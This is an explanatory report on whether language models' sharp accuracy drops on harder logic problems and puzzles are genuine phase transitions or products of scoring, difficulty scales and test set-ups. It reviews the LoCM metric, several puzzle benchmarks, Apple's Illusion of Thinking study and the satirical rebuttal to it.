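# Sharp drops in language models' accuracy on harder logical reasoning: phase transitions or effects of measurement

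## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve many problems in formal logic but make more mistakes as the problems get harder. Researchers disagree about whether this decline is abrupt or gradual. In several experiments, accuracy stays high over a range of easy problems and then falls steeply, sometimes to the level of guessing. Some researchers describe this fall as a phase transition, by analogy with water turning to ice. Others think the underlying decline is gradual and only looks abrupt because of how researchers score answers, rank problems or run the tests. The difference matters for predicting failures. If accuracy declines gradually, results on moderately hard problems give some warning of failures on harder ones, but if it drops suddenly at a critical point, results on problems easier than that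 may give none.

### What makes a deduction problem harder

*Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a short problem in the usual format. The premises are that Wynter has dense fur, that she is playful, and that if she has dense fur, she is either playful or soft-furred, but not both. The task is to decide whether the statement "Wynter is not beloved by others" is true, false or uncertain. The right answer is "uncertain", because the premises imply that Wynter does not have soft fur but contain no information about whether others love her.

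A slightly longer problem needs two steps of inference. Peyton picks words carefully and listens attentively. Anyone who does either is a reserved speaker, and anyone who is a reserved speaker or a thoughtful listener builds meaningful connections. Peyton is therefore a reserved speaker, and so builds meaningful connections. This makes the statement "Peyton does not build meaningful connections" false.

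Zhang and colleagues also work through a much harder case, with twelve premises about a philosophy called Kaizen. The statement to judge is that Kaizen promotes redistribution. Any philosophy that leads to progress inspires cooperation. Kaizen does not inspire cooperation, so it does not lead to progress. Inspiring continuous change would lead to progress, so Kaizen does not inspire continuous change. Kaizen must either inspire continuous change or support growth, so it supports growth. Supporting growth implies fair sharing, which rules out social balance. Redistribution requires social balance, so the statement is false.

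| Problem | Premises | Logical operators in the premises | Inference steps | Facts left open | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wynter | 3 | 2 | no chain reaches the statement | 2 | Uncertain |
| Peyton | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | False |
| Kaizen | 12 | 16 | 6 or 7 | 7 | False |

"Logical operators" here are the words that give a statement its logical structure: "not", "and", "or", "if", "either but not both", "all". Some take more effort to reason with than others. For example, "either but not both" often requires the solver to split the problem into cases, while a plain "and" does not.

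The column of open facts roughly indicates the size of the search space. The premises leave seven yes-or-no facts about Kaizen unstated, which allows 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, combinations, and each further unknown doubles that number. Even a good solver, which does not check every combination, has to choose which premises to combine at each step, and a larger space offers more ways to choose badly.

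All of these quantities rise together across the three examples, but they don't have to. Five of the twelve Kaizen premises play no part in the argument above, and an examiner could add fifty more irrelevant ones without lengthening the proof. The number of steps also depends on which proof is counted. The solution that Zhang and colleagues print has seven steps, but one of them (that Kaizen does not embrace small changes) is unnecessary, and the argument works in six. "Harder" can therefore mean several things, and anyone who plots accuracy against difficulty has to pick one or mix them.

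### Accuracy curves and scoring

An accuracy curve plots the share of problems that a model answers correctly against the difficulty of the problems. Zhang and colleagues rank problems by their Logical Complexity Metric (LoCM), a score computed from weighted counts of logical operators and the number of inference steps, and sort them into nine bins. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model whose weights Google has published, scored 93.3, 92.3, 90.2, 83.6, 69.7, 49.5, 50.8, 41.9 and 40.5 per cent, from the easiest bin to the hardest. These results are useful here for the shape of the curve, and are little guide to what stronger models can do. Accuracy falls by about 3 points over the first three bins, then by 34 points between the fourth and the sixth. In this report, "collapse" means a steep fall like this over a short stretch of the difficulty scale, whatever its cause.

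The chance level is the accuracy that guessing would give. With three options it is one third, so a score of 40.5 per cent is much closer to total failure than it looks. If a model solves a share *s* of the problems and guesses blindly on the rest, its accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)/3, so a score of 49.5 per cent means it solved only about 24 per cent of the problems. A model that can no longer solve any will level off near one third, so a flat stretch at the bottom of the curve is partly a product of the answer format. On a puzzle with an open-ended answer, the chance level is close to zero and accuracy can fall further.

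Scoring rules matter more when an answer has many parts. In a logic grid puzzle, the solver fills in a table, say of who lives in which house and keeps which pet. Exact match gives credit only if every part is right, while partial credit rises with the share that is right. If a grid has 20 cells and errors in different cells are independent, a model that gets each cell right 99 per cent of the time gets the whole grid right 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per cell, it gets 36 per cent of grids right, and at 90 per cent, it gets 12 per cent right. Over the same range, partial credit falls only from 99 to 90 per cent.

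A true/false/uncertain question has no cells, but it can still receive a graded score because a language model assigns a probability to each option. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, class ordinary multiple-choice marking as discontinuous because the mark depends only on which option has the highest probability. With three options, the mark can fall from full to zero when the probability of the right option falls from 34 to 32 per cent. Their continuous alternative is the Brier score, which for a two-option question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model puts on the right option.

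### Phase transitions and crossovers

Physicists describe a phase transition using a control variable, which the experimenter changes, and an order parameter, which measures which state the system is in. The order parameter is typically zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. When water freezes at ordinary pressure, the control variable is temperature, and a suitable order parameter is how closely the molecules follow a regular crystal pattern. This order parameter stays at zero as the water cools from 20°C to 5°C, then jumps at 0°C.

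The jump is a true discontinuity only in an idealised system of infinitely many molecules. In a small cluster, the average order changes quickly but smoothly over a range of temperatures, and the range narrows as the cluster grows. A glass of water has more than 10<sup>24</sup> molecules, so the range is far too narrow to measure. A phase transition in this sense is a change that becomes discontinuous, or at least non-smooth, at a critical value of the control variable as the system grows without limit.

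A crossover is a fast change that stays smooth however large the system gets. One formula can represent both. Let a quantity fall from 1 to 0 as the control variable *x* passes a value *c*, in a system of size *N*:

$$A_N(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k_N (x - c)}}$$

The constant $k_N$ sets the steepness, and the fall from 90 to 10 per cent spans about $4.4/k_N$ in *x*. If $k_N$ grows without bound as *N* grows, the curve tends to a vertical step and there is a phase transition, but if $k_N$ levels off, there is a crossover. The two curves can be identical at any one size, so a single steep curve cannot show whether the drop is a phase transition or a crossover.

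The fact that language models and logic problems are finite does not by itself rule out phase transitions, since a glass of water is finite too. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, argue that large finite systems represent phase transitions correctly, as "incipient singularities". They draw on finite-size scaling, the study of how a curve's steepness and position change with system size. The physical definition does require something that can grow, and it is not obvious what that should be for a language model solving logic problems. It could be the number of unknowns in the problem or the size of the model, but it cannot be difficulty if difficulty is already the control variable.

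Zhang and colleagues use the term more loosely. They define a logical phase transition as a sharp drop in accuracy within one or more critical intervals of LoCM, beyond which accuracy settles again. This definition sets no condition on size, so a curve could satisfy it and still be a crossover.

### Bigger models and harder problems

The phrase "phase transition" entered the discussion of language models through a different graph, one that plots performance against the scale of the model. Scale is measured by the computation used to train the model or by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On one set of addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to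 zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, where performance rose sharply. Wei and colleagues also called this kind of change a phase transition. Schaeffer and colleagues answered with the mirage argument, the claim that such jumps come from applying non-linear or all-or-nothing metrics to smooth improvement.

Two questions need separate answers. One is whether an ability jumps as models grow, with the problems held fixed. The other is whether a single model's accuracy drops suddenly as the problems get harder. Zhang and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma 3, so their results can be used to examine both. In the fifth difficulty bin, the models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters scored 38, 56, 62 and 70 per cent, an uneven rise with no obvious jump from failure to success. But the largest model's accuracy collapses across the bins, as described above.

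Arguments about model size need reworking before they apply to difficulty, as the arithmetic of exact-match scoring shows. Schaeffer and colleagues approximate the accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) as *p*<sup>*L*</sup>, where *p* is the probability of getting one token right. This treats errors as independent, which they admit is not strictly true. As models grow, *L* stays fixed and *p* rises. With *L* = 20, accuracy goes from about 1 per cent at *p* = 0.80 to 82 per cent at *p* = 0.99, which can easily look like a sudden gain.

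The same formula can describe a fixed model on longer problems if *L* is the number of steps. With *p* = 0.95, accuracy is 77 per cent at 5 steps, 60 at 10, 36 at 20 and 13 at 40. The decline is steepest at the start. The formula therefore produces a sudden rise in accuracy as models grow, but not a sudden fall as problems get longer, at least without some further assumption.

Researchers can also sample difficulty more finely than model size, because models come in only a few sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four models in the GPT-3 family, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and a graph with gaps that wide may look abrupt for lack of points in between. A program that generates logic problems can fill almost any gap on the difficulty axis, so sparse sampling is a less plausible explanation for a sharp drop there. But difficulty, unlike parameter count, has no natural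 unit, and the steepness of an accuracy curve depends on the unit.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, observe that researchers have argued about emergence entirely from benchmark curves. They regard an abrupt curve as neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the older sense of the physicist Philip Anderson, which requires that a simpler, higher-level description of the system obey laws of its own. By that standard, knowing the shape of a curve would not establish whether anything inside the model had reorganised. The same caution seems right for a collapse in accuracy on hard problems.

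### What "artefact" can mean

Critics who call a collapse an artefact may have any of three things in mind, and each calls for a different check.

A scoring artefact comes from the rule that turns answers into marks. In the grid puzzle, for example, exact match falls by 46 points as accuracy per cell slips from 99 to 95 per cent. Researchers can check for such an artefact by scoring the same answers again with partial credit.

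A scale artefact comes from the choice of difficulty axis. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99, and needs every step to be right, has an accuracy of 99, 90, 37 and almost 0 per cent at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. Plotted at equal distances, as on a logarithmic axis, these points show a plateau followed by a collapse. With the same model and scoring, accuracy at 100, 200 and 300 steps is 37, 13 and 5 per cent, which on an ordinary axis is a curve that flattens out. One can check for this artefact by redrawing the curve against other reasonable measures of difficulty.

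A test-condition artefact comes from the set-up of the experiment. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that researchers at Apple have used to study such collapses, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. This takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves for *n* discs, or 32,767 for fifteen. A model that has to write out every move will exceed its output limit once there are enough discs, and an all-or-nothing score then drops to zero even if every move up to that point was correct. A model can also be marked wrong for correctly replying that a puzzle has no solution, if the marking program requires one. To identify these artefacts, the experimenter has to look at the individual failures.

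A collapse in accuracy can be real without being a phase transition. A model that gets nearly every two-step problem right but does little better than guess at seven steps is unreliable at seven steps, even if its accuracy declined smoothly in between. Exact match is also often the right scoring rule, because a proof with one invalid step is not a proof. The objection that a collapse is an artefact properly applies to the claim that it was sudden. Only some test-condition artefacts also cast doubt on whether the model failed.

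### The four positions

Four positions recur in the literature, and different ones may be right about different experiments. Zhang and colleagues hold that the collapse is a real change of regime, in which a model's reasoning fails once logical complexity passes a critical level. The mirage argument, originally made about model size and here applied to difficulty, is that the quality of the model's work declines smoothly and the metric makes the decline look abrupt. A third position is that every step carries a small risk of error and these risks accumulate over the many steps of a long problem, which would explain the drop without a critical level or a misleading metric. The fourth position accepts that there is a threshold but places it in the problems, because some families of logic problems change character at a critical ratio of constraints to unknowns, whether the solver is a language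 model or a conventional program.

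## The case that logical reasoning undergoes phase transitions

Zhang and colleagues made the fullest case for a real phase transition in a paper first posted in January 2026 and published that July by the Association for Computational Linguistics. They report that accuracy collapses as problems get harder, and that neither extra training nor better prompting moves the point where the collapse begins. The second finding is important if it holds, because a steep drop alone could have many causes, including an ordinary build-up of small mistakes. If training reduces a model's mistakes and the model still breaks down at the same point, the breakdown looks more like a limit on what the model can handle at all.

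### A scale for logical difficulty

Zhang and colleagues needed problems whose logical structure they could count. They started from ProverGen, a system in which a language model writes varied English around proofs that a theorem prover has checked. They extended it into a dataset called NSA-LR, with 15,800 training problems and 1,500 test problems. Each premise and proof step is written in both English and first-order logic, the standard notation for statements built from words like "all", "some", "not" and "if". GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max translated each statement independently. A program checked the grammar of the formulas they agreed on, and people settled the disagreements.

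The prompt contains the English and formula versions side by side, followed by the options true, false and uncertain. The formulas make a model less likely to misread the English, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from a mistake in deduction.

The difficulty score, LoCM, is

$$\text{LoCM} = \sqrt{\sum_{o} w_o\, n_o + 2h}$$

where $n_o$ is the number of times operator *o* occurs, $w_o$ is its weight and *h* is the number of inference steps. "And" and "or" have a weight of 1, negations and quantifiers ("all", "some") 2, conditionals 3, and exclusive "or" 3.5. The table works through an invented problem and two of the problems introduced earlier, counting only the operators in the premises.

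| Component | Weight | Invented problem | Peyton | Kaizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And, or | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Quantifiers | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Negations | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Conditionals | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Exclusive or | 3.5 | 1 × 3.5 = 3.5 | 0 | 3 × 3.5 = 10.5 |
| Inference steps | 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 × 2 = 14 |
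| Total | | 24.5 | 16 | 52.5 |
| LoCM (square root) | | 4.95 | 4.00 | 7.25 |

The unnecessary step in the printed Kaizen proof barely changes the score, which would be 7.11 without it. The square root matters more, because it compresses the upper end of the scale. Raising the score from 4 to 5 takes 9 more points in the total, or three extra conditionals, while raising it from 7 to 8 takes 15 more points, or five extra conditionals.

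Zhang and colleagues tried five versions of the formula's outer function and kept the square root because it correlated best with accuracy, at −0.399 against −0.391 for the plain total. They also defended the operator weights by their correlation with accuracy. They therefore partly fitted the scale to the failures it is supposed to describe, which guarantees some decline in accuracy along the scale but doesn't guarantee a sudden one. The weights also add little, since the number of steps alone gives a correlation of −0.370.

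A better argument for LoCM is that accuracy fell as LoCM rose even among problems with similar numbers of premises, so LoCM measures something beyond the length of the problem. Accuracy fell from 96.8 to 85.4 per cent on problems with one to five premises, and from 77.8 to 49.6 per cent on those with 14 to 17.

### Sixteen models and their critical intervals

The sixteen models were four from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 32 billion parameters), five from Qwen3 (1.7 to 30 billion), four from Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion), GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.1. Zhang and colleagues asked each model for its reasoning and a final answer, with the temperature set to zero so that it always produced its most likely next token. They then plotted accuracy across the nine bins in order of increasing LoCM and marked the critical intervals.

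Zhang and colleagues define a critical interval without giving a number for how sharp the drop must be. A model can have more than one such interval, which they compare to ice melting at 0°C and water boiling at 100°C.

They found one or two such intervals in every model they tested. In the easiest bin, fifteen of the sixteen models scored above 80 per cent, and the smallest Gemma scored 55 per cent. In the hardest bin, nine scored within three percentage points of chance, which is one third. This is the most striking part of the evidence because it suggests that these nine models could not do the hardest problems at all, rather than just making more mistakes on them.

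The other seven models scored between 40 and 50 per cent in the hardest bin. After the correction for guessing described earlier, GPT-4.1 Mini still solved about 15 per cent of these problems and DeepSeek V3.1 about 20 per cent. "Collapse to guessing" fairly describes most of the smaller models but overstates the drop in the stronger ones.

The pattern recurs across model families, so it isn't a quirk of one company's training methods, but it could still come from the test problems, which were the same for all sixteen models. If one kind of awkward proof happens to become common above a certain LoCM, every model's accuracy will drop at about the same point.

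Model size had less effect than one might expect. Qwen2.5 14B scored 70.2 per cent overall, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 68.3. Among the Gemma models, those with 4 and 12 billion parameters had two critical intervals, while the smallest and the largest had one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the transitions do not depend on size in any simple way. But a gradual decline measured with some noise would also show one steep patch in some models and two in others, and their bin-by-bin figures are consistent with that reading. The comparison with water is also strained here, because liquid water has properties that neither ice nor steam shares, whereas the evidence distinguishes the middle stretch of a two-interval curve only by its middling accuracy.

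### Attempts to move the threshold

The claim that the threshold does not move rests on experiments with one small model, Qwen2.5 7B. Zhang and colleagues first compared direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs the model to write out its working before the answer. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy on NSA-LR from 49.6 to 57.7 per cent. They then trained the model on a curriculum that began with easy problems and added harder ones as progress levelled off. Averaged over five sets of logic problems, the training raised accuracy by 1.26 points for direct answers and 3.95 points with chain-of-thought.

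In each case the curve was higher but still fell steeply over roughly the same range of LoCM. Zhang and colleagues infer that the collapse comes from "intrinsic properties of current model architectures" and of how the models produce answers, and that tuning and prompting cannot remove it.

This is not strong evidence, because the interventions were weak. A gain of one to four points means that the training removed only a small part of the model's errors. If errors simply accumulate, removing so few would move the curve only slightly, perhaps too little to see with nine bins. On a falling curve, a small upward shift is also hard to distinguish from a small shift to the right.

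With chain-of-thought, the trained model improved most on the problems with the highest LoCM, by 7.4 points. Training only on hard problems also raised accuracy on hard problems but lowered it on easier ones. If the model had reached an intrinsic limit, one would expect training to help least on problems beyond that limit.

The same group has since reported a result that weakens the claim. *Semiotic logical hexagon theory for LLM logical reasoning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure called HexLogicAgent, which lays out what a statement could mean before the model begins to deduce. For "all cats are playful", it lists six related claims: all are, none are, some are, some are not, either all or none are, and some are while others are not. The model then tries to prove both the statement and its negation, and checks its verdicts against the logical relations between the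 six claims.

This procedure raised average accuracy by 2.4 to 2.7 points on three frontier models, and the group reports that it substantially delays the decline as complexity rises. The gain is smaller than the 3.95 points from curriculum training with chain-of-thought, which supposedly did not move the threshold, though the two gains are not strictly comparable because the models and test problems differ. Still, if a more careful procedure can push the limit back, the model's architecture does not fix it. The later paper also attributes many failures to models not fully understanding the statements, rather than to deduction itself, which is hard to reconcile with a critical depth of deduction.

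### How far the set-up reaches

Zhang and colleagues ran all their open models compressed to about four bits per parameter instead of the usual sixteen. This compression can reduce accuracy somewhat, and any loss per step would lower accuracy most on long proofs. Compression cannot explain the whole pattern, because accuracy also fell for GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.1, which they list as closed models and did not compress. It could still have made the drop steeper in the other thirteen models or moved it to easier problems.

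A more serious limit is that the models wrote very little. In an analysis of response length, completions ran from 24 to 415 "pseudotokens", a rough substitute for tokens. Even the longest would average only about 60 pseudotokens for each of the seven Kaizen steps, although the requested format has the model write out each step's facts, rule and conclusion in both English and logical notation.

Accuracy was 95 per cent for the shortest completions and about 40 per cent for those above 180 pseudotokens. Zhang and colleagues sensibly treat long answers as a sign of difficulty rather than a cause of error, since harder problems drew longer answers. But the comparison covers only completions of up to a few hundred tokens, so it doesn't show what a model could do with several thousand.

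Some of these models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.1, have a "thinking" mode that lets them reason at much greater length, but nothing in the description of the experiment indicates that this mode was on, and the short completions suggest it was off. The results therefore apply to models answering after brief working. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer, could have a later threshold or a curve of a different shape.

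### Nine families of puzzles

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested reasoning models in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026). They reported results for GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen Plus, using the thinking mode where a model offered one. Stronger models have replaced most of these, so the results matter here for how performance fell, not for the level of complexity at which it fell.

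The tests covered nine families of puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, checker jumping, river crossing, Boolean satisfiability, cryptarithmetic (sums in which letters stand for digits), graph colouring, water jugs, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Like Apple's researchers in their earlier puzzle study, Utsho and colleagues kept each puzzle's rules fixed and used instances at five or six levels of difficulty.

A separate program checks the answers for each family. For the Tower of Hanoi, it carries out the moves one at a time and rejects the whole answer if the model moves a disc that is not on top of its peg or puts a larger disc on a smaller one. For satisfiability, it checks that the model's choice of true or false for each variable meets every constraint. Nobody has to judge how convincing the reasoning sounds, and guessing almost never succeeds except on the smallest instances. This removes the floor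 of one third in the NSA-LR results, but it makes the scoring all-or-nothing.

The program for checker jumping accepts a jump over any piece, although the rules allow a piece to jump only over one of the other colour. This mistake can only have helped the models, so it does not explain their failures.

| Family | Levels that all six models solved | Results at higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 1 and 2 | Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4 |
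| Water jugs | 1 to 3 | Only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4, and no model solved level 5 |
| Satisfiability | 1 and 2 | Most failed from level 3, but GPT-5 Pro succeeded up to level 6 |
| Rubik's Cube | 1 to 3 | Failures began at level 4, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |
| Sudoku | None | Only Kimi K2 and GPT-5 Pro solved even level 1 |

The pass rate, averaged over all models and puzzles, fell most between levels 3 and 4. Utsho and colleagues report that accuracy often fell by more than 50 per cent beyond a puzzle's threshold, and they call the pattern phase-transition-like. In the water-jug puzzle, for example, all six models succeeded at level 3 and five failed at level 4.

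The study shows that sharp-looking drops are not confined to small models, short answers or multiple-choice questions. It is harder to say how sharp the drops were, because the levels have no common unit. The levels are also defined around where models usually fail, so accuracy will tend to drop at those points. Level 3 is where "systematic errors begin to appear", and level 5 is "beyond typical LRM [large reasoning model] capacity".

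The protocol also does not specify the number of attempts per level. This matters for individual curves because a model that attempts only one puzzle per level can score only 0 or 100 per cent at each. Any change in its curve is therefore a jump between the two, even if its chance of success was 80 per cent at one level and 60 per cent at the next.

### Every falling curve has a steepest point

Utsho and colleagues define the threshold $\lambda^*$ as the level of complexity at which accuracy falls fastest:

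$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda} \left| \frac{d\,\text{Acc}(\lambda)}{d\lambda} \right|$$

Here $\lambda$ is the complexity of the problem and $\text{Acc}(\lambda)$ is the share of correct answers. The formula gives the value of $\lambda$ where the accuracy curve is steepest, whether it is rising or falling.

With a handful of levels, this amounts to finding the biggest drop between neighbours, and any list of falling numbers has a biggest drop. Suppose a model's true accuracy over six levels is 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 per cent, a steady decline with no threshold. If the researchers set ten problems at each level and the model happens to get one fewer right than expected at level 3, the measured figures are 100, 80, 50, 40, 20 and 0. The definition then places a threshold between levels 2 and 3, where accuracy fell by 30 points.

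Even without bad luck, a coarse scale guarantees large drops. If a model's accuracy falls from 100 per cent to zero over five levels, at least one of the four steps between levels must be a drop of 25 points or more. A relative measure guarantees even larger drops. In the straight-line example, the step from 40 to 20 per cent is a 50 per cent decline, and the step from 20 to 0 is a 100 per cent decline.

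The definition would also assign a "threshold" to the smooth curve $p^L$. Because the curve is steepest at the start, this threshold would fall at the easiest problems, where the model is almost always right.

Using the steepest point to locate a threshold is reasonable if there is other evidence that a threshold exists. The steepest point isn't itself such evidence, because a phase transition, a crossover and a gently bending curve all have one. Utsho and colleagues come close to conceding this in discussing their study's limits. They note that finer levels might reveal gradual decline within the intermediate range, and they suggest that future work use segmented regression, which fits a series of straight lines to the curve and estimates where the breaks fall, with a margin of error.

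### Would sound reasoning fail gradually?

Utsho and colleagues also use the shape of the decline to judge how the models reason. They hypothesize that a model carrying out an algorithm would get worse gradually as problems became harder, while one that matched familiar patterns would fail abruptly. Since they observed abrupt failures, they conclude that the models depend on brittle heuristics.

The first half of the hypothesis conflicts with a formula in the same paper. For the Tower of Hanoi, the paper estimates the chance of a correct solution as $p^{2^n-1}$, where *n* is the number of discs and *p* the probability of getting one move right, and says this leads to a sharp collapse. A solver that follows the correct procedure throughout but slips on one move in a hundred solves 93 per cent of three-disc puzzles, 73 per cent with five discs, 28 per cent with seven and under 1 per cent with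 nine. The biggest drop, about 25 points, comes between six and seven discs. If the solver slips on only one move in a thousand, accuracy falls fastest at around ten discs, and about as steeply. The solver's accuracy therefore collapses even though its reasoning is sound by any ordinary standard.

A solver that makes no mistakes can fail even more abruptly if it reaches the kind of output limit described earlier. If it could output at most 10,000 moves, it would solve every puzzle with up to thirteen discs and none with fourteen. Utsho and colleagues set token limits meant to be ample at the lower levels and did not raise them at the higher ones, to see whether models would give up before reaching the limit. A sudden failure at a high level could therefore also come from running out of tokens.

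Conventional search programs also have uneven limits. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) shows that a standard solver's effort on random satisfiability problems with 75 variables peaks near 4.26 constraints per variable. A correct program with a tight time limit could therefore fail near that ratio and succeed at lower and higher ratios.

The second half of the hypothesis is also doubtful, because pattern matching produces an abrupt fall in accuracy only if the share of familiar puzzles falls abruptly. Suppose a model can solve only puzzles that resemble ones in its training data. If such puzzles make up 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the total at successive levels of difficulty, the model's accuracy will decline in a straight line even though it has no algorithm for solving them.

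Utsho and colleagues also have evidence for heuristics that does not depend on the shape of the curve. Models often stated the rules of a puzzle correctly and then broke them, for instance by moving a disc from beneath another. They lost track of the puzzle's state in long solutions, and longer working did not reliably make them more accurate. These observations show that the models executed the rules unreliably, but not that they lacked a procedure. Someone who knows a procedure well can also lose their place in it, and after one unnoticed slip, later moves may be illegal even if the method is right.

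The remaining argument is that success in one family of puzzles did not carry over to others, as it should if a model had a general ability to reason. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved satisfiability problems at level 6 but almost no Sudokus. This argument assumes that each level is about equally hard in every family, and the results suggest otherwise. Utsho and colleagues list Rubik's Cube among the puzzles on which models fail earliest and the Tower of Hanoi among those on which they get furthest. Yet at level 3, all six models solved the cube, while some failed at the Tower of Hanoi.

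## The case from reasoning models on puzzles and graph search

Utsho and colleagues followed the approach of *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Apple researchers released that study in June and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They found that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to zero once puzzles passed a certain size, even though the models were well below their output limit. The study drew wide attention, and critics objected strongly, partly because some of its puzzles had no solution. Researchers at the University of Washington and Purdue University later built a graph-search test that avoids the study's main flaws, and they also found steep drops in accuracy.

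### Four puzzles and a fall to zero

The Apple team chose four puzzles whose size they could increase in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In checker jumping, red and blue checkers at opposite ends of a row swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In river crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks, moving one top block at a time.

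| Puzzle | Size *n* | Moves needed | Reported collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Discs | 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 | Begins at 7 or 8 discs (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker jumping | Checkers of each colour | (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River crossing | Pairs of actor and agent | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Roughly proportional to *n* | 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

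Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. They analysed 25 runs per model at each puzzle size, and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and scoring was again all-or-nothing. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the sizes at which they failed apply only to models of that period.

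On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models while writing less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were ahead. On the largest, both kinds scored zero, so longer reasoning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The team also gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens and counted a puzzle as solved if any one of several attempts succeeded. Both still failed on the largest puzzles, so bad luck on single attempts is an unlikely explanation.

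Shojaee and colleagues also tested the models with an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a procedure should take less work than inventing one. But on both puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without the algorithm. They concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding a solution.

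Critics replied that the Tower of Hanoi algorithm is so well known that the models had probably learned it already, so the prompt gave them no new information. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the same thing happened with checker jumping, which is less familiar. However, the algorithm they supplied for checker jumping is a brute-force search that tries each checker in turn and backs up when it gets stuck, without indicating which move is right. The model still had to find the solution, so only the Tower of Hanoi test measured whether models could follow a known procedure.

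### Shorter working on harder puzzles

The reasoning models produced longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to produce less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although most were far below their token limits. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The study's most interesting evidence for a real change of regime is that the model's working gets shorter on puzzles past the point where accuracy collapses. Occasional slips would make a model fail more often on longer puzzles, but they would not explain why it puts less work into them. The shorter working suggests that the model is doing something different on these puzzles.

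Shojaee and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign of a fundamental limit on how much extra computation can help these models. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR quoted by The Decoder, thinks the models recognise that they would have to write out thousands of error-prone moves, so they look for an alternative, which he calls "evidence of good judgment". *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a re-examination of two of the puzzles, also suggests that the models implicitly recognised that they could not finish.

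If Chan is right, accuracy could collapse abruptly even if the models haven't reached a limit on their reasoning. If a model works carefully on puzzles needing up to 100 moves but gives up on longer ones, its accuracy will drop sharply past 100 moves. This habit would presumably come from training, and different training could change where the drop occurs. Researchers could test this by making the models keep working on the larger puzzles and checking whether accuracy recovers.

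On hard puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often settled on a wrong answer early and then used up the rest of its token budget without correcting it, so not every failure is a case of giving up, either.

### A joke that became the main rebuttal

Within days of the study's release, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiments. Alex Lawsen had written the comment largely with Claude Opus, an AI model that he first listed as an author and then removed because the preprint server does not allow AI authors. The comment made four main objections:

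- At about ten tokens per move, a full answer to the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi needs some 330,000 tokens, about five times the limit of 64,000.
- River crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Apple's researchers had included such puzzles and marked every answer to them wrong.
- The Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be much harder to find than a merely correct one. The simulator accepted any correct solution, but the models had no way of knowing that.
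- Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 15 discs when Lawsen asked for a short computer program that prints the moves. He ran too few trials for a reliable success rate.

Lawsen later said the comment was a joke, and The Decoder reported that it was full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes him as saying he intended "obvious satire" and realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conferences regularly receive submissions of about that quality. Many readers had taken it seriously. Shin (2025) presented it to a journal club as the work of Anthropic researchers, then published a correction, adding that the satire worked because it raised legitimate concerns.

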